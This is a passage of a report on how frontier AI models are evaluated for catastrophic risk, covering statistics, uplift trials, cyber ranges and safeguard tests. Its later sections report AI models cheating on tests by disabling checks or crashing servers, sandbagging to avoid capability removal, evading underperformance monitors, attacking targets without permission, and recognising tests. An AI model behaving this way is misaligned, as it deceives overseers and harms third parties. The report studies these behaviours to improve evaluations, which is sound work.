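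All three measures are legitimate, but they measure different things. Counting any success is appropriate when modelling an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise when an attempt has worked. Requiring a majority of successes better reflects the position of someone who can't tell good answers from bad. The Network lets evaluators choose, and asks them to use the measure that fits the ability they are testing.

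### Checking the AI grader

Software can mark a hacking task exactly by checking whether the model has retrieved a secret string of text from the target system. It can't do the same for a written plan or an explanation of why an experiment failed, so evaluators often use a second language model to mark these answers against a rubric written with the help of specialists.

The Network wants evaluators to have people mark a representative sample of the answers an AI grader has marked, and to compare the two sets of marks. The percentage of agreement alone is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes raise or lower the score. Suppose the grader agrees with people on 90 answers out of 100. If it wrongly passes five answers and wrongly fails five, the mistakes cancel out and the average score is about right. If it wrongly passes all ten, the score is ten points too high.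 This could easily happen when wrong answers are confident and fluent.

Evaluators can correct for this kind of bias. In prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques the Network mentions, the AI grader marks every answer, people mark a sample, and the evaluators adjust the overall score by the average difference between the two sets of marks on that sample. If the grader wrongly passed ten answers in a sample of 100, they would subtract ten percentage points. The correction has a margin of error, here about six points either way, so a small human sample can still leave it unclear which side of a threshold a model falls on.

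The Network also suggests using several graders or several rubrics and measuring how much they agree. Human graders disagree too, which limits how closely anyone should expect an AI grader to match them.

### Keeping the records

An average score doesn't show why a model failed. The model may have lacked the ability, refused the request, misread the instructions or run out of tokens, and only the first of these is evidence that it is safe. Someone has to read the transcripts to tell which happened.

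The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of what the model received, what it wrote and what its tools returned, along with the AI grader's working. The logs should identify the exact version of the model, the test code and every setting. Evaluators should begin with small trial runs and label them as trials so that nobody mistakes them for results.

AISI has people review transcripts for its published capability results, but reading every transcript is often impractical. The US institute at NIST had too many for people to review when it looked for cheating, so it used language models to score them against a list of known problems. AI reviewers, like AI graders, need to be checked against human judgement. Besides cheating, transcripts can show signs that a model has recognised the test.

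### How wide is the margin of error?

Suppose the earlier model's score of 60%, against a threshold of 65%, came from five runs on each of 100 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things that the 60% might describe. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well the model does on exactly these tasks, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on all the tasks of this kind that could have been in the benchmark. The two have different margins of error.

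Suppose the model is run five times on each of the 100 tasks, and it almost always solves some and almost never solves others, so that its success rates per task have a standard deviation of 0.4. Chance affects the overall score through both the variation between runs of the same task and the selection of tasks for the benchmark.

The figures above are enough to separate the effect of luck between runs from that of differences between tasks. For a single run of a randomly chosen task, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance of the five-run averages is 0.4², or 0.16. Averaging five runs removes four-fifths of the variance due to luck, so the difference of 0.08 is four-fifths of that variance. Luck between runs therefore contributes 0.10 to the total, and differences between tasks contribute the other 0.14.

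The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, and the standard error is the square root of the score's variance.

| What the evaluator assumes | Variance of the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only these 100 tasks matter | 0.10/500 = 0.0002 | 60% ± 2.8 points |
| All 500 runs are independent | 0.24/500 = 0.00048 | 60% ± 4.3 points |
| The tasks are a sample of their kind | 0.14/100 + 0.10/500 = 0.0016 | 60% ± 7.8 points |

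The middle row is misleading because it treats five runs of one task as runs of five different tasks. Its interval is too wide for the first question and too narrow for the second. This mistake is also the easiest to make, because 500 results look like 500 independent pieces of evidence.

The first two intervals end below 65%, so an evaluator using either would report that the model had not reached the threshold. The widest interval extends to 67.8%, so it does not rule the threshold out. It is the right one to use here because a safety threshold is nearly always about an ability, and no attacker will face these particular 100 tasks. If the developer had agreed to treat a threshold as crossed unless the evidence ruled that out, the developer would have to add the safeguards.

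Running each task 50 times instead of five would narrow the widest interval only from ±7.8 points to ±7.4, whereas running 250 tasks five times each would bring it just below ±5. The small benefit of extra runs limits what evaluators can gain from tools such as optstop, which AISI released to keep a test running where results are uncertain and stop it where they are already precise.

Splitting the tasks three ways also leaves fewer for the final score, which makes it less precise. If the evaluators had only 100 tasks and kept 25 for the final score, the interval would be about ±16 points. Evaluators with so few tasks have to choose between tuning properly and measuring precisely. Small benchmarks are common in the areas where the stakes are highest, because experts need a long time to write hard, realistic tasks.

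Even the widest interval may be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the tasks were a random sample of their kind, whereas people write benchmark tasks and choose them partly for convenience. Task writers may also be poor judges of how hard a task is for a model. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, NIST analysed the results of 22 models on a set of science questions and found that the difficulty assigned by the question writers was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

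Keller and colleagues recommend a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In their tests, it gave similar scores with narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

### What the guides leave out

The Network's guide explicitly excludes interpreting results and designing new tests. NIST's draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, but statistics can only establish how sure an evaluator should be of the 60%. Someone still has to connect the tasks to a threat to determine what the 60% means for the chance of a damaging attack.

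The Network's members have not agreed on whether evaluators should use "risk models", which are much like threat models. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists this as an open question. Those with doubts pointed out that many evaluations, such as routine comparisons on public benchmarks, do not measure risk. This is a fair reason not to require a risk model for every test, but a weak one for tests of catastrophic risk, because the choice of which ability to test and what threshold to set depends on a risk model.

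The Network's guide also leaves out agent tasks, for which it refers readers to NIST's draft and other work. This is a large gap, since the hacking tests described above are agent tasks. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance. The guide leaves out uplift studies too. NIST began to fill that gap in November 2026 with a separate draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US administration's term for AI).

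The Network also does not settle which steps a small organisation could skip when it lacks the resources for all of them. France's institute offers a partial answer, which AISI summarises. It recommends that evaluators first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it, then start with quick tests and go deeper only where those find something.

### Reliability as an objective

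Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST concentrates on what models can do and treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It calls for making reliability an objective in itself and repeated runs a basic requirement. It divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as reworded instructions, the model's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures.

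An average score can't show how consistently a model performs on each task. A model that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 scores 60%, and so does a model with a 60% chance on every task. A tester can identify which tasks are beyond the first model, but the second might succeed or fail at any of them. NIST found a milder version of this contrast in its own data. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of table problems and a set of logic problems, but they were more consistent on individual table problems.

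Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models often coped well with technical faults, yet failed when someone phrased the same request differently. The researchers call these findings preliminary and warn that errors in a benchmark's answer key distort reliability measures more than accuracy, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

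Their case is strongest for companies that want to rely on a model. For misuse, it depends on the attacker. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of five, an attacker who can try ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success, so the model's inconsistency offers little protection. Inconsistency matters much more when a failed attempt would alert the victim or use up scarce materials.

McFadyen and colleagues found that on five of the six benchmarks they analysed, newer models solved the tasks within their reach more consistently than older ones. This is more encouraging than the previous result, or more worrying if the tasks are dangerous. However, the researchers gave the models large budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer, and they did not test reworded instructions or ask the models to predict their own failures. The two results are compatible because "reliability" covers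 different things in each. A standard that required evaluators to report reliability would have to specify what the term covers.

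## When are studies with people or simulated attacks needed?

By early 2025, written tests could no longer show that a model lacked the knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay for METR (2026) by an organiser of a later laboratory trial. But this score did not show whether a beginner could use the model's answers.

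Laboratory work depends partly on skills that people learn through hands-on practice, such as keeping a sample free of contamination. Specialists also write many benchmark questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer, so the score is closer to measuring how much the model could help someone already competent.

In hacking, a model may need no human help, but one that can perform single steps may still fail to complete an attack. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Question-and-answer tests don't measure this ability, and practical tests of separate skills can miss it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra on individual network-attack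 tasks. On the hardest simulated company network built by Britain's AISI, however, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

Small differences in a model's success rate per step become large differences over a long attack. If an attack had 32 independent steps and allowed no retries, a model that succeeded at each step 94% of the time would complete 14% of its attacks. A model that succeeded 99% of the time would complete 72%.

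### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift study in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks on their own. They received safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no laboratory instruction. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off.

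The tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered completion of all three as the main outcome before the trial began. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
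| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. The tests for the whole group were one-sided, meaning they tested only for improvement, and two-sided tests would give P values about twice as large. The result for regular attenders is the only significant one for completing a task, but it was one of several comparisons and excludes people who dropped out, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

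Other measures mostly favoured the models. People with models finished the cell task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose to run an analysis that pooled the tasks. It put the typical gain in success at 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

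Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the group with access to models thought less of them at the end than in the second week. Forty per cent of that group never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. But those who uploaded more images, or used the models more, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

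### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead. Active Site, which ran the trial, concedes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

The trial does rule out a large increase in the success rate for people like its participants using similar models for eight weeks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with models, a gain of 15 percentage points. That is well outside the 95% interval for the difference, which, calculated from the published counts, runs from roughly 9 points in favour of the internet to 6 points in favour of the models.

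The trial's result does not exclude a doubling of the success rate, because going from 6.6% to 13% adds less than seven points. For catastrophic risk, the ratio matters more than the difference in points, because the expected number of successful attacks grows in proportion to it. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore about right to say that models did not turn beginners into virologists, but too strong to say that they did not help.

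The trial's result also applies only to the models of mid-2025. Participants in the model group could use Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and GPT-5 became available during the trial. These models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the same beginners could do much better with a newer model that made fewer such mistakes. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. That made the trial easier than a real attempt, but a determined group would also have more than eight weeks.

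A December 2025 press release from Britain's technology department (DSIT), *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, summarised AISI's research in more alarming terms. It said models helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". The two findings may be compatible, since they may concern different tasks and kinds of help. But in the Boston trial, more than half of the people without models managed to grow cells, a task the organisers had expected to be hard. Without a comparison group, evaluators can easily misjudge what non-experts can do without a model.

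### What a standard for uplift studies would fix

*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, compiles practices for uplift studies and benchmarks, from design to documentation. The practices are meant to ensure that a study shows the effect of the model and not of something else, that the result holds for other people and settings, and that others can reproduce it. In interviews for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues asked 16 people who had run uplift studies what goes wrong in them. Ten of the 16 had worked on only one. The problems they described, and those of the Boston trial, suggest what a standard would have to settle.

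- Participants should resemble the people in the threat model, including in their skill with AI. Most of the studies recruited whoever was convenient. One interviewee complained that researchers also confuse how well people use a model now with how well they will use it after a few years' practice, which is often what a safety decision depends on.
- The comparison group needs a defined set of tools. The Boston researchers had to block the AI answers in search engines. Four of the 76 people in their comparison group still reported occasional use of AI, and leaving those four out changed no conclusion.
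- The study has to last long enough for some people to succeed. A long study raises another problem, because developers update their models while it runs. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest keeping fixed versions. The Boston researchers added new models as they came out, which is more realistic but makes it harder to say which model the result describes.
- Researchers should name one main outcome in advance and have people who don't know the groups judge it. They should record intermediate steps too, since a count of successes alone would have hidden most of the difference between the Boston groups.
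- The sample size should follow from a realistic guess at how many people will succeed without AI. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% and got 6.6%. They suggest larger pilot studies. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

A standard should also specify what a study must show before a developer can cite it as evidence of safety. Hong and colleagues designed their study to detect an improvement. A small, noisy study of that design is likely to find no significant effect, which a developer could then present as reassuring. Medical researchers who want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one must choose a margin beforehand and show that the difference lies within it. The same rule for uplift studies might require the whole 95% interval to fall below a doubling of the success rate. If models made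 no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded with or without them, a study would need about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of meeting that requirement, six times as many as in the Boston study.

### Simulated attacks

For hacking, the closest equivalent to a laboratory trial is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into from start to finish. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reported that by May a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10. Both ranges were small networks without defences.

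Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The network has stronger security controls, and its builders planted no route to a successful attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, announced that both models had solved it without human help.

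| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The institute regards the results as a minimum, because larger budgets, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve them.

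The conditions also helped the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits that AISI acknowledges: one standard protection was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest security updates, and the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, but no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise".

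Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It is also not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But given the security the centre commonly finds in British company networks, it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some of them on their own.

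Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and found it hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, with a success rate of 52% compared with 51%. A real intruder would need this skill, but Zero Energy barely tested it.

Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", whereas AISI found that the same model could compromise a "hardened" network every time. The testers may have meant different things by "hardened", and AISI's setup error may account for some of the difference. OpenAI's Critical threshold also depends on the word, so a standard would need to define it by listing the protections in place, how recent the security updates are, and whether anyone is actively defending the target. The standard would also need to specify the model's starting position, goal and budget. AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from two starting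 positions, one outside the network and one inside.

A standard should also require runs on several networks. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 74% on this network, but they don't establish the rate on others.

The specification should also cover containment. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection. An AISI incident report disclosed that earlier in 2026, during one of its routine hacking tests, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

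### Testing the safeguards, and asking experts

Zero Energy and the Boston trial both measured what models can do with their protections off. A company that releases a model with protections on also needs to know how well those protections withstand attacks, which testers measure in two main ways.

The cheaper way to test safeguards is to send the model a fixed set of forbidden requests, disguised in various ways, and count the refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of such requests about hacking, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice and block a persistent user, which adds protection that the refusal rate alone doesn't measure. Fixed sets are most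 useful for checking that old weaknesses haven't returned, which OpenAI does by testing new models against attacks that succeeded earlier.

The other way is to have skilled people attack the safeguards and record how long they need. According to DSIT, the time AISI's testers took to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Every system they tested still had some weakness. Hours of expert work are closer to what matters, which is the effort an attacker needs, but the figure can quickly go out of date. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method of finding these general bypasses in the best-defended systems. A standard for safeguard tests should therefore require testers to report their skill, time, tools and access alongside the result, and require a new test when attack methods improve.

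In an expert assessment, specialists can read a model's plan for an experiment and judge whether it would work, or identify the missing step that would stop a beginner. This takes days instead of months. It may also be the only practical option where the threat is a team of experts designing something new, since researchers would struggle to recruit enough such teams for a trial or to define success. But specialists are better at judging a plan than at predicting what beginners will do with it, as the forecasts for the Boston trial showed. A standard could call for specialists' judgements of plans and treat their predictions about beginners as guesses.

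### Keeping up with new models

According to METR's essay, AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Some kinds of evidence are much easier to gather in that time than others.

| Evidence | To set up | To test another model |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading biology benchmarks | About $0.4 million and $2.9 million | Software reruns the questions |
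| Zero Energy | Five months | About $2,000 for 12 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost |
| Boston trial | $1.9 million in all; over a year's work for four people | New participants and another eight weeks |

The main obstacle is time rather than money. The trial cost less than one of the benchmarks, but four new frontier models came out while it was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. The National Cyber Security Centre estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by four to six months in hacking. If the lag in biology is similar, anyone may already be able to download a model as capable as those a trial tested by the time its results appear.

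METR's essay therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies apply to each new model. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. A company can do this for a model running on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model once the weights are released.

Two trials a year would also be a slow way to learn what a benchmark score means in practice. Each trial gives only one or a few comparisons between scores and real success rates, and models tend to outgrow a benchmark within months. A short study of one difficult laboratory step looks like a more promising substitute. Active Site points out that success rates on individual tasks were closer to 50%, which made differences easier to detect with the same number of people. But in Boston, the group with models did better at nearly every step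 without finishing more often, so researchers would first have to show that progress on the chosen step leads to success overall.

How good a substitute for a study with people or a simulated attack has to be depends on what a company uses it for. Biology benchmarks seem to have overstated how much mid-2025 models helped beginners. A company that added safeguards because of them would have inconvenienced some legitimate scientists, which is tolerable in return for a quick and inexpensive warning. A standard could accept such a test as grounds for adding safeguards but require a much better one to justify leaving them out.

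For that second purpose, the test should be easier than the real attack, so that failing it is evidence that the model couldn't carry out the real one. Zero Energy, with nobody defending it, met that condition for GPT-5.6 Sol, as long as the model had a large enough budget. The test can no longer rule out that ability in a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, so a standard that named particular tests would need a way to replace them within months.

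## Why can a carefully run test still give the wrong answer?

Testers can follow every rule on budgets, settings and statistics and still misjudge a model. They have to assume that the model has not seen the tasks before and is trying to solve them as intended, and neither is certain. The direction of an error matters as much as its size, because a company whose testers underestimate a dangerous ability may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

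### Questions the model has seen before

A benchmark's questions or answers may have been in a model's training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. It raises the score because the model can recall answers that it could not have worked out. In a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score overstates the risk, which is the safer error. In a test of good behaviour, it understates the risk, since a model trained on the test's scenarios may behave well in those and badly in others.

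One remedy is to use test material newer than the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's exposure to old flaws had affected the result, so it built another version from material dating from June to August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also identifies several behaviour tests that the company built only after it had finished training the model.

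The other remedy is to keep new questions secret, because they stop being new once someone publishes them. NIST opened a programme for this on 24 July 2026, described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Owners of unpublished data contribute a dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes each model's scores with their uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests.

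The programme does not yet cover catastrophic risk. Its first tasks involve quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on other data. But the arrangement would suit tests on dangerous subjects, where publishing the questions could do harm.

Outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, so a standard could require evaluators to publish a representative sample and hold back the rest. A much higher score on the published questions than on the secret ones would be a sign of contamination. The standard would also have to cover tests that evaluators run on a developer's own servers, because the developer could keep a copy of every question.

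### Tests that are too easy

A benchmark is saturated when every strong model scores near the top. Its scores then understate how capable the best models are and hide the differences between them. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, for example, is only a lower bound on its ability. On the harder ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, which leaves room to measure stronger models.

A benchmark can also reach its ceiling well below 100%. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, a medical test, is close to the point where the remaining differences are mostly noise, although Astra scored only 58.3 out of 100. Evaluators therefore need to check why models lose the remaining marks. If the cause is faulty questions or inconsistent grading, a better model won't score higher.

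Even a test with harder tasks can soon become too easy. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if a new test's longest tasks were four times as long as models could manage, models would catch up within ten months. Two models have since beaten the trend by a wide margin, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

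A standard can require evaluators to show that a test still contains valid tasks that current models fail, and to retire the test if it doesn't. OpenAI dropped two of its older security tests for this reason. The standard should also stop developers from citing equal scores near the maximum as evidence that a new model is no more capable than the previous one.

### Shortcuts

A model can also earn a score without the ability that the test is meant to measure. The US institute at NIST, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched its old records of agent tests for such cases and published the results in December 2025. It defines this "cheating" as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the testers built it. Some models found the solution somewhere they were not meant to look, and others satisfied the automatic grader without doing the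 task.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Runs that succeeded this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looking up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in the code so that it passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting a known flaw) | Crashing the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

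These rates are lower bounds, since CAISI's search may have missed some cases. Most are too small to matter, but an error of 4.8 points would raise a score of 60% almost to a threshold of 65%. The cheating on CVE-Bench was concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, where CAISI found that several models had exploited the same loopholes, so repairing those tasks would remove much of the error.

Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and suspects that the details of a model's training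 matter more.

Task difficulty probably matters too. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's runs. When OpenAI gave the same model some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and planted a forbidden shortcut, it seriously attempted the shortcut 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, but OpenAI cautions that this result is limited evidence about other tasks.

Cheating makes a model look better at the skill being tested than it is, but testers for catastrophic risk shouldn't discard runs in which it cheats. An attacker isn't bound by the test's rules, and crashing a server is a real attack, even if a crude one. It makes sense to mark the run as a failure at the intended task and record separately what the model did.

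Evaluators can close many loopholes in advance. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the institute now runs coding tests offline and lets models in hacking tests install software but visit only approved websites. CAISI also rewrote its instructions, because rules can be too strict as well as too loose. One rule had forbidden models to look up any additional information about a software flaw. Read literally, it banned downloading the software's source code, even though CAISI considered that reasonable because human researchers often do it. Such a rule could make a model look less capable than it is.

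Transcript review can catch many of the remaining cases of cheating. CAISI's AI reviewers became more reliable once the institute gave them the intended solutions. Asking the tested model about its own behavior is not a substitute, because models in AISI's experiments described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that models wrote before acting was not much more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of its cases.

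Since a model's own account is not enough, a standard should require the full logs that the Network asks for. Logs also let others correct a result later. When SWE-bench users found a loophole, they could use the published logs to work out how much it had affected the rankings. CAISI learned from such logs that other evaluators were running the same benchmark without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. Every benchmark should specify which tools and rules apply, so that nobody has to learn this from transcripts.

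AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents acted outside their assigned tasks in several evaluations in 2026, and that Britain's institute paused its riskiest hacking tests before resuming most of its evaluation work. Standards for dangerous tests therefore have to cover the safety of the testing as well as the accuracy of the results.

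### When testers get a weaker model

Sometimes a score is too low because the system answering the questions is weaker than the model testers think they are measuring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists compression, software bugs and wrongly formatted prompts among the causes. Developers can make such mistakes too. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test incorrectly.

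Safeguards can also make a careful test give the wrong answer. When outside testers evaluated Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic's system passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how two testing companies dealt with this. Artificial Analysis found that the older model had answered about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and counted those answers in the score. Vals AI published one score that included the older model's answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. It also found that nearly 100% of biology and hacking questions were refused.

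Either kind of score can fairly describe what a customer gets, but neither measures what Fable 5 could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The difference between the two is largest in the subjects that matter most for catastrophic risk. This is one of the easier problems to fix. A standard can require developers to tell testers whenever a different model answers, and require testers to report how often that happened. To measure dangerous abilities, testers also need a version without the safeguards.

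### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is the most worrying error for a safety test because it makes a dangerous model look harmless. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025) that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid having its capabilities removed, so that it could pursue a long-term goal. It also found that the goals in a model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive the model was. The result shows that a model can sandbag, but not how often one would in an ordinary test.

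Testers often can't tell from a model's actions alone whether it is unable to do a task or unwilling to. Its written reasoning may help, but OpenAI found that when Astra was told to underperform, it could do so without alerting monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

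OpenAI had instructed Astra to hide its underperformance, so the experiment is not evidence that it does so unprompted. But it shows that when such monitors find nothing, this is only weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging. As part of elicitation, testers can train a model further on the task and see whether its score jumps. They can also look for odd patterns, such as a model that solves hard questions but fails easy ones. A standard could require both checks, but no accepted method can rule out sandbagging.

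### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in real use. Testers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. Apollo found such statements in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Given those rates and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way about the model's safety.

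More realistic tests help. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them from partway through, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original work was 0.76%, so the tests did not perfectly imitate real use.

A test can understate or overstate the risk, because a model might behave well when it thinks it is being watched, or carelessly when it thinks nothing is real. AISI encountered the second possibility when it tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets it had no permission to attack, but it had often considered that the environment might be simulated. AISI could not yet say how far this had influenced Astra's actions.

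Researchers also disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, including some in which awareness affected safety-relevant behaviour and another in which the effects were small at most. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was similar, at about 57%, when OpenAI left out every case where either model had mentioned a test. That is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI could not leave out any cases where a model recognised a test without saying so.

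### Why silence proves little

AISI's tests of two Claude models show that judging a model's awareness of being tested by how often it mentions it can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in only 2.3%, which would suggest that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths. But when AISI asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Asking is also an imperfect measure, because the question may prompt a thought that the model did not have during the task.

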